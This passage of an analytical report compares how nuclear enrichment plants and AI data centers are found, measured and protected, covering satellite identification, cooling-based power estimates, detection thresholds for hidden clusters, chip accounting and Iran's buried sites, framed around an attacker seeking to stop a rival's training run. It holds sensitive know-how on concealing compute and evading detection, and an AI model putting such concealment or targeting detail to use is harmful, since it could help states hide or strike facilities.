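These delays depend partly on what governments chose to reveal, and some writers believe intelligence services knew much more than they said. The case is strongest for Natanz. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues that the United States had watched Iran dig two huge holes there and told the IAEA, and that someone then leaked the information to the exile group. Lewis (2007) cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American intelligence had suspected an enrichment plant for about a year, based on images and procurement data. He also reported that Washington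 had briefed the IAEA in mid-2002, before the group's press conference.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that the exile group got its evidence from Israeli intelligence. The leaker's identity remains uncertain, but either version would mean that a government found Natanz first. According to the officials, a government also found Fordow first.

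Governments have good reasons to keep such discoveries secret. According to the National Security Archive's files, the CIA feared in 1978 that a diplomatic protest would help Pakistan work out how much American intelligence knew. The Symington Amendment also required the United States to cut off aid to a country that imported enrichment equipment, unless the president granted a waiver. Saunders and Pickering warned that a cutoff would damage relations with Pakistan at a dangerous time for the region, so an administration that wanted to continue the aid had little reason to announce what it knew.

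Still, the Pakistani files show American officials doubting British evidence in private, when they had no public to mislead. This doesn't support the idea that Washington knew everything from the start. Some intelligence about Pakistan's attempts to import components dated from 1977, but it came up in high-level discussions only in January 1979, more because officials failed to connect the information they had than because they lacked it.

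The evidence that any government knew of Iraq's enrichment plant before the war is weak. In Gsponer (2001), the physicist André Gsponer recalls concluding in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons, and he doubts that the plant was unknown before the war. A 1995 report from ISRI, his institute in Geneva, also questions whether the program was a surprise. But Gsponer's inference doesn't show that a government had found the plant, and he made it three years before Davis and Kay say the work began.

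The conduct of the war is also evidence against it, since planners who knew that Tarmiya was the center of Iraq's bomb program are unlikely to have left its bombing to a diverted plane. Even after inspectors had begun to understand the role of the calutrons, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on them. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (September 1991) listed calutron parts among program components unknown before the war.

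An attacker needs its own intelligence service to have found a plant, whether or not the public knows about it. The dates when Natanz and Fordow became public therefore overstate the delay before discovery, while nine years is probably about right for Iraq.

### Plants that nobody found

The record omits any plant that nobody found, and it may be incomplete even for the countries it covers. Davis and Kay worried in 1992 that Iraq still had a hidden centrifuge facility, because the parts it admitted importing were more sophisticated than the centrifuges it had handed over. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had based its centrifuge program at a site near Baghdad and had concealed the site's role from inspectors for four years. Hecker and others suspected that engineers in North Korea had first built and run centrifuges somewhere other than Yongbyon,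 because the engineers had apparently filled the hall there so quickly.

The known plants also tend to be large. Iran planned more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz and about 3,000 at Fordow. Saunders and Pickering put Pakistan's plans at 7,000, and North Korea claimed 2,000 at Yongbyon. The plant Habib describes, which would make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, needs only 1,000 older centrifuges, and Davis and Kay thought a plant of that size would be relatively easy to hide.

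Pakistan and Iran also bought parts abroad, which gave foreign governments another way to detect their programs. A small plant built entirely from domestic parts, like the ones that worry Kemp, would involve no such purchases. The delays in the table are for large programs, most of which needed foreign suppliers, so they probably understate how long a small, self-sufficient program could stay hidden.

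## How data centers are identified and measured from outside

Companies usually announce a large AI data center, apply for permits and build it in the open over a year or more. Researchers without access to secret intelligence can therefore find these sites and estimate their size from news reports, public records and commercial satellite images. Finding out what the computers inside are doing is much harder.

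### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually starts by reading company announcements, local news, commercial databases and social media posts, and by using AI tools to search for permits, which often give an address. If its researchers know only the county, they look through satellite images for freshly cleared land and compare the buildings there with data centers they already know. After reading that Amazon had data centers in a Mississippi county, they recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others, as when the team found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

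From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. The team tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

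A large power supply isn't enough to identify a site as an AI data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a big data center's power lines are easy to see in satellite images, since public images already show the lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants with similar needs. An analyst who follows a big power line may therefore find a smelter instead. Cryptocurrency mines are even easier to confuse with AI sites, because they are also buildings full of computers that give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. The largest use up to 500 MW, more than twice the average facility power of the AI sites in Epoch AI's catalog.

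Ordinary data centers also make AI data centers harder to identify. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 very large American data centers that were operating between May 2024 and April 2025, about four times as many sites as Epoch AI lists worldwide. Listing big data centers is evidently feasible, and much of the remaining work is deciding which of them hold AI chips.

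Outsiders usually have plenty of time to identify and measure a data center. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels ten meters across, show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

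### From cooling equipment to megawatts

A data center's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team looks at cooling mainly to estimate power, which it then uses to estimate computing capacity and cost.

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

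IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The team calls the ratio of facility power to IT power, which is 1.2 or 1.4, the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). The cooling overhead is a smaller correction, needed because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Its capacity is therefore between the IT power and the facility power.

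The published example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates that it can remove about 30 MW of heat. The seven together come to 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the towers' capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute count as one cooling-tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies:

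144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. Both are amounts of heat, not IT power. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the building's IT power must be between about 175 and 210 MW. The lower figure assumes the largest possible cooling overhead, and the higher figure assumes none.

When a company reveals how many chips a site has, the team can multiply that number by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to allow for the other IT equipment. It trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Air quality permits provide another check. American data centers normally need one because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower.

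These methods sometimes give different results. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas, estimates of each building's facility power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the team settled on 147 MW.

### Accuracy, errors and coverage

According to Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 200 MW, the true figure is probably between about 143 and 280 MW. That is precise enough to distinguish a frontier site from a minor one, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

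Some of the team's other results look better than this. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. In cases where it had only another estimate to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118% of that figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so it would probably be less accurate at a new site. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

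The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. The team applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which also have fans on top but remove much less heat. The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind would be easier to miss.

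Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, yet one of them can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now a building without visible cooling may still be an AI data center.

Forecasts are less reliable than measurements because plans change. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The latest version of its catalog lists 1.475 million, up from 1.11 million in late November, and Colossus 2 is now also the largest site by power, with an IT load of 1,246 MW. But Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. The latest entry for that site lists 676 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW of facility power at the usual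 ratio for large operators.

At its launch in November 2025, the catalog covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 16, 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest version lists 99 sites. The estimated share for December 3 is 46%, with an interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, based on chip sales.

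Outsiders could probably find more than 46% of AI capacity. The researchers concentrate on the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leave out data centers that began operating before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is in places they haven't tried to list. Some is probably in sites too obscure to appear in the news or in any database, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. An intelligence agency with more analysts and better images would presumably find more of them. The 46% figure doesn't measure how well an owner could hide a site from such an agency.

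### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists used two case studies to examine how much satellite images add to company statements. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's catalog, so it is not a fully independent test of the method.

In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework seemed to be nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement gave a date of December 2026 for the first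 phase.

An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards in the area. Nothing in the yards indicated a data center, and the author could interpret the image only with hindsight. American officials had the same difficulty with Fordow.

The second case was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the first large data center of the company now called SpaceXAI. The author estimated part of its grid supply at 150 MW by comparing the size of the equipment with that of similar equipment nearby, whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility later announced the same figure. An estimate based on cooling was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

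Images also helped local residents hold the company to its permits. It had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The author concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's experience fits this, since its image searches mostly begin with a written clue. Smaller data centers are even harder to find because they may occupy part of an existing commercial or industrial building.

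### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may stand empty while its owner waits for chips or power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to infer what its buildings contain. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers than the rest, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. From the cooling on four buildings in the other zones, they inferred 286 MW of IT power.

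The log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small signs of activity to identify which buildings were running. One satellite image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts," which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording the picture. The log also mentions parked cars. Based on these signs, three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. The log puts their IT power at 170 MW, after adjusting for a local report that only about 76% of the racks in the area were in use, which images could not have shown.

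Thermal images can show activity more directly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating. The British company SatVu sells similar images from orbit. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, SatVu's first satellite photographed the heat of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas before its camera failed. The company launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and its images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters across. Each pixel in the images Bernstein used to identify the Portsmouth diffusion plant covered more than a thousand times that area.

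At that resolution, an analyst could probably tell a hot roof from a hot cooling unit. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its images can record activity day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. SatVu has an interest in promoting its product, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for further research. The picture of the Texas mine shows that computers are running, but the main limitation is that an AI data center would give off the same kind of heat.

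Exhaust gases are another sign of operation at sites that burn their own fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes measurements of pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The measurements came from a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers. The method works only for data centers with their own large fuel-burning power source, and it too measures energy rather than computing.

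### What stays out of sight

In late 2024, a year before Epoch AI launched its catalog, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was hard to tell from images how many chips a data center had, what type they were or how much power they used. The Federation responds in its study that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity, even though the chips are not visible.

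Epoch AI's power estimates have since supported the reply, as they are accurate enough to be useful. They give a site's capacity rather than its consumption at any moment, because a satellite image shows the number of cooling fans but not how fast they are running.

Heim and Pilz's point about chips has held up better. When an owner doesn't disclose which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of the site's computing power. By the catalog's figures, 100 MW of IT power supports about 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only about 48,000 at Huawei's campus, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Huawei campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

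The user of a site can be as uncertain as its chips. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon. In November 2025, 404 Media quoted Epoch AI's methodology as describing the arrangement for any given site as "sometimes secret." The current version has "often secret." The entries in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* are typical of what the catalog can offer, as is the one for Huawei's campus:

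| Site | IT power | Chips | Likely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | Four types of Google chip (estimated) | Google DeepMind ("speculative") |
| VNET, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C (estimated) | ByteDance ("possibly") |
| Huawei, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B (estimated) | Probably a range of customers |

Outsiders may not know whether a site is one training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them. Its figure for a large campus may therefore combine several separate clusters.

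An attacker who wants to stop a training run most needs to know whether a site's chips are training a model or serving customers, but images show this least well. Outsiders usually learn it from the companies or their employees. VNET has described its campus as handling requests related to training. Huawei's documents indicate that its campus has servers designed for both jobs. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train models there. That information came from people familiar with the project, and even a perfect image of the finished site could not confirm how the chips are used.

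Electricity use may be a better clue to what the chips are doing. Chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive at different times. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether power use reveals the task. They attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The step in which training updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognize.

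They also tried four ways of disguising training as serving. For three of the four, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of the samples of training, without prior examples of that disguise. The experiment required a probe on the hardware and millions of readings a second, which an inspector invited into the building could arrange but a foreign government watching from outside could not.

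*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores looking for the rhythm of training in a data center's total power use, which would need less access. The detector tries to follow this rhythm as it drifts, while smaller jobs run in the background. But the study relied on simulated measurements rather than ones from real data centers. The method would also require detailed meter readings, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would be unlikely to allow.

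Inspectors at an enrichment plant can at least look for uranium particles from past work. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue.

Human sources are valuable for identifying what data centers do, as they were for Iraq's calutrons. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to check for secret AI work. But an insider's information can go out of date quickly, because the owner can switch chips from serving customers to training a model without any change visible to a satellite.

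## How large a hidden AI cluster could be

Researchers can catalog large AI sites partly because the owners rarely try to hide them. A state that feared an attack might try to hide its sites, and few studies have estimated how large a cluster it could keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten give the most direct estimate. They conclude that unconcealed sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them.

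At one kilowatt each, that range corresponds to 10 to 100 MW. Even 10 MW is 50 times the power of the centrifuge plant Habib described, which could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

### Detection at different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether governments could enforce an international agreement to limit AI. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping known data centers from breaking the rules, controlling new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Inspectors inside a building can watch 100 chips as easily as 10,000, but 100 chips are much harder to find.

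The 10,000 figure depends mainly on cooling. A 10 MW site needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site needs only equipment that many ordinary businesses have, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive outward sign of a 0.1 MW site.

A search for smaller sites also has to cover many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low, but an intelligence agency could still examine every site above 10 MW individually. At 0.1 MW, it would also have to consider millions of other businesses that use as much electricity as a small data center.

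Other methods also have limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the rival's airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk, and even Iraq's huge program went nine years before a defector exposed it. Combining several methods improves the odds, because one may detect a site that another misses.

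The conclusion that concealed sites "cannot be ruled out" is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how likely it is that a state could hide, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of that size on the seabed and judge it a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement.

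### The test behind the threshold

The evidence that satellites can find 10 MW sites comes largely from a test that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Clymer's software, which classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center, recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are very weak evidence about small sites in general. If the software could recognize half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range recognition begins to fail. The threshold is less precise than the round figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

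Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the software mistook other buildings for data centers. False alarms would be a serious problem in a real search. If a country had a million buildings to check and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to investigate a thousand false alarms to find perhaps a few hidden clusters.

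Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one, so Epoch AI's searches mostly begin with a written clue.

Unconcealed sites smaller than 10 MW may also be detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but can't rule it out at smaller sizes. They cite no comparable test for concealed sites.

### Counting chips

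An attacker can also estimate the size of hidden clusters from chips instead of buildings. If it knows how many chips manufacturers have made and who owns most of them, the number left over is a rough upper limit on how many could be in secret clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips. They take their figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these as well, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

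A hidden cluster would reach a million chips only if one owner had collected all the missing chips in one place, so the largest is probably much smaller. But the million-chip bound excludes chips with known owners, and a company could keep some of those at a secret site, perhaps on its government's orders. Epoch AI's catalog of sites covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so many chips with known owners have no cataloged location.

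Counting is also too imprecise to rule out the clusters that concern Koopmanschap and Barten. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be 0.5% of the 20.2 million, and one of 10,000 would be 0.05%. To rule out the smaller cluster by counting alone, an analyst would have to account for all but one chip in every 2,000. With a million missing, about one in 20 is unaccounted for.

Smuggling makes the count even less reliable, because a chip that passes through another country may appear in sales records under the wrong owner. Kondi (2026) shows in *Covert Compute* that outsiders can still reconstruct part of this trade without secret intelligence. The report, published by C4ADS, a research organization that investigates illicit networks, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China despite American export controls. One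 of the companies it examines is a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny.

### Chips compared with centrifuges and uranium

Chips should be easier to track than centrifuge parts because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. By contrast, Kemp argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge with its own resources.

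A large order of AI chips is also less ambiguous than an order of centrifuge parts. British officials worried that the inverters Pakistan had ordered might really be for a paper mill. A paper mill would have no use for 10,000 AI chips, although the buyer could still claim to want them for ordinary cloud services.

These advantages are weaker against a state with its own chip industry. China can produce AI chips domestically, and its government could keep some of them out of public records. Foreign analysts may know where the factories are without knowing how many chips they make or where the chips go.

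Nuclear inspectors also compare the uranium a plant receives with what it ships and stores, and investigate any unexplained difference. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects, whereas uranium passes through a plant as a gas and leaves small amounts behind in the equipment. But this accounting covers only what inspectors know about, which is why they missed Iraq's calutrons.

A hidden stock of chips loses value faster than a hidden centrifuge plant. Centrifuges can run for about 25 years, and highly enriched uranium is just as useful in a bomb ten years later. Chips become outdated as competitors buy better ones, so a secret project would need new deliveries to keep up, and each delivery could expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began.

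### What inspections would add

Many proposals for finding hidden chips assume the rival has agreed to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and measure how long it took to reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the location. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, while reliable location reports would probably need more secure chips.

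*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how states could verify compliance with rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It proposes six largely independent approaches: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is meant to help find hidden data centers as well as check known ones. The paper lists satellite images separately, as one of several less robust supplements.

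An attacker would have far fewer options. Of the six approaches, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation, and they call its effectiveness unclear. The devices and chip features also need more research before they can withstand a determined cheater.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own ways to monitor AI computing power without relying on a rival's consent. It also wants the US Commerce Department to keep track of sales of American chips. These are recommendations for work still to be done, so they don't show that the agencies can already find a hidden cluster.

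### Estimates of covert projects

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The researchers recommend the agreement and predict its effects. Because either side might cheat, they also estimated how many chips China could divert to a secret project.

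A reader in the online discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quoted an estimate, with 80% confidence, that a hidden Chinese cluster would have 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating.

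In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million, and a reply added that this figure did not yet account for detection. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000.

Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six writers, says in the same post that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The narrow-looking percentages come from the team's model, as there is no public record of covert AI projects to base them on.

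Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a simpler version of the estimate, in which governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and 1.5% would stay hidden. That hidden share is slightly above the top of the project's range. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text, so his figure is not an independent estimate. He says investigators would find most chips in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

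The United States could probably obtain Nvidia's records without an agreement because Nvidia is an American company, but China could not. Neither country could count on seeing the records of the other's chipmakers. An attacker acting alone might therefore miss more than 1.5%.

According to Alexander, the researchers calculated that a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because it would have so little of the world's computing power. In the scenario, the world total is 400 times as large, and about half of it is used for AI research. The agreement also slows the development of better algorithms that the project could copy. If governments instead restricted everyone's computing power, a hidden cluster of the same size would be much more important.

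Applying the estimated share to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count gives about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. This overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000, although the AI Futures Project's estimate is a national total that could be spread over several sites. Both estimates depend heavily on judgment, so the overlap only weakly supports either.

### Hidden clusters and the current frontier

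The table compares possible hidden clusters with two known sites. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the proposed agreements, if the chips averaged a third of their peak speed. Each missing chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site that is mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 10,000 | 0.7% | 4.8 years |
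| Top of the range for a concealed site | 100,000 | 7% | 175 days |
| Google, Omaha | 199,000 | 13% | 88 days |
| All missing chips in one place | About 1 million | 68% | 18 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 100% | 12 days |

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be as large as the world's leading site was in mid-2024. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would cost $4.5 billion and one of 10,000 would cost $450 million, before any extra expense for secrecy.

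The known sites are also still growing. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. A hidden cluster that stayed at 100,000 would go from half the size of the Omaha site to a ninth of its size in less than two years.

An attacker could miss a cluster of 100,000 chips and still find most of the computing power its rival needed to stay ahead in a race. But if the attacker feared a particular capability that took 10²⁶ operations to develop, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach it in about six months.

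## Burying and armoring each kind of site

Burying a site can make it harder to destroy even after outsiders have found it. Iran has done this with its enrichment program for more than twenty years, putting successive sites under more rock. No company or government has publicly disclosed putting a frontier training cluster underground, and the underground data centers that companies describe are far smaller than the leading AI sites.

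### How Iran went deeper

Iran built the main halls at Natanz in the early 2000s and buried them. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, used satellite images to measure the two largest at about 190 by 170 meters, or 32,000 square meters each. According to press reports citing American officials, the walls were more than two meters thick. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that Iran had most likely put the plant underground so it could withstand an air attack. The plant began partial operation in February 2007, according to NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*.

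Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) report in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* that these halls are only eight meters below ground. An encyclopedia article, *Natanz Nuclear Facility*, gives the same depth but adds that Iran reinforced the roof in 2004 and put 22 meters of earth on top. Iran's next plant is far deeper than even 22 meters.

Iran built that plant, Fordow, by converting a former Revolutionary Guards tunnel complex inside a mountain. Its two halls were designed for about 3,000 centrifuges in all, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. The plant is reportedly at least 80 meters deep, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

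Iran also dug a small tunnel complex in the mountains beside Natanz in 2007, then left it dormant for more than a decade. In July 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked a surface workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced it would build the replacement inside a mountain. Work began late that year at a peak called Pickaxe Mountain.

Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies made the first estimate of the new tunnels' depth, 80 to 100 meters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023). They worked from satellite images, mainly by measuring the piles of excavated rock. CSIS cautions that the piles show how much rock came out but not whether the tunnels run up, down or level. International inspectors have never visited the site, DW reports, so nobody outside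 Iran can check the depth.

| Site | Work began | Published depth | Planned or possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main halls at Natanz | About 2001 | 8 meters, perhaps plus 22 meters of earth | 50,000 centrifuges |
| Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | At least 80 meters | 3,000 centrifuges |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Late 2020 | 80 to 100 meters | A few thousand advanced centrifuges |

The size given for Pickaxe Mountain comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*, which assesses what Iran could install there. Iran has admitted only to planning a centrifuge workshop.

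Pickaxe Mountain still seems unfinished after almost six years. In *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso judged in autumn 2025 that construction was in its late stages. CSIS found more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year, but doubted in September that the facility could enrich uranium yet. Israeli intelligence has reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain, but CSIS could neither confirm nor rule this out.

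Analysts have found another deeply buried site in Iran, under construction since December 2025, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). Its purpose is unclear, but it may be a missile base.

The deeper plants are much smaller than Natanz, but Albright and Hinderstein calculated that 4% of the capacity they estimated for Natanz could produce enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons a year. Iran could therefore leave the rest of its capacity near the surface and still have a dangerous plant inside a mountain.

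Burying these sites has not kept them secret or safe. Analysts have followed the work at Pickaxe Mountain from the beginning, and American aircraft struck Fordow in June 2025.

### Why centrifuges suit burial

Albright and Hinderstein roughly estimate that a centrifuge needs about one square meter of floor, and the older design that Habib studied uses about 200 watts. At 200 watts each, the 50,000 centrifuges planned for Natanz would use 10 MW, or about 156 watts per square meter of the two main halls. This is almost exactly the power density that Wood and colleagues consider typical. AI chips filling the same halls at the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume would use 320 MW.

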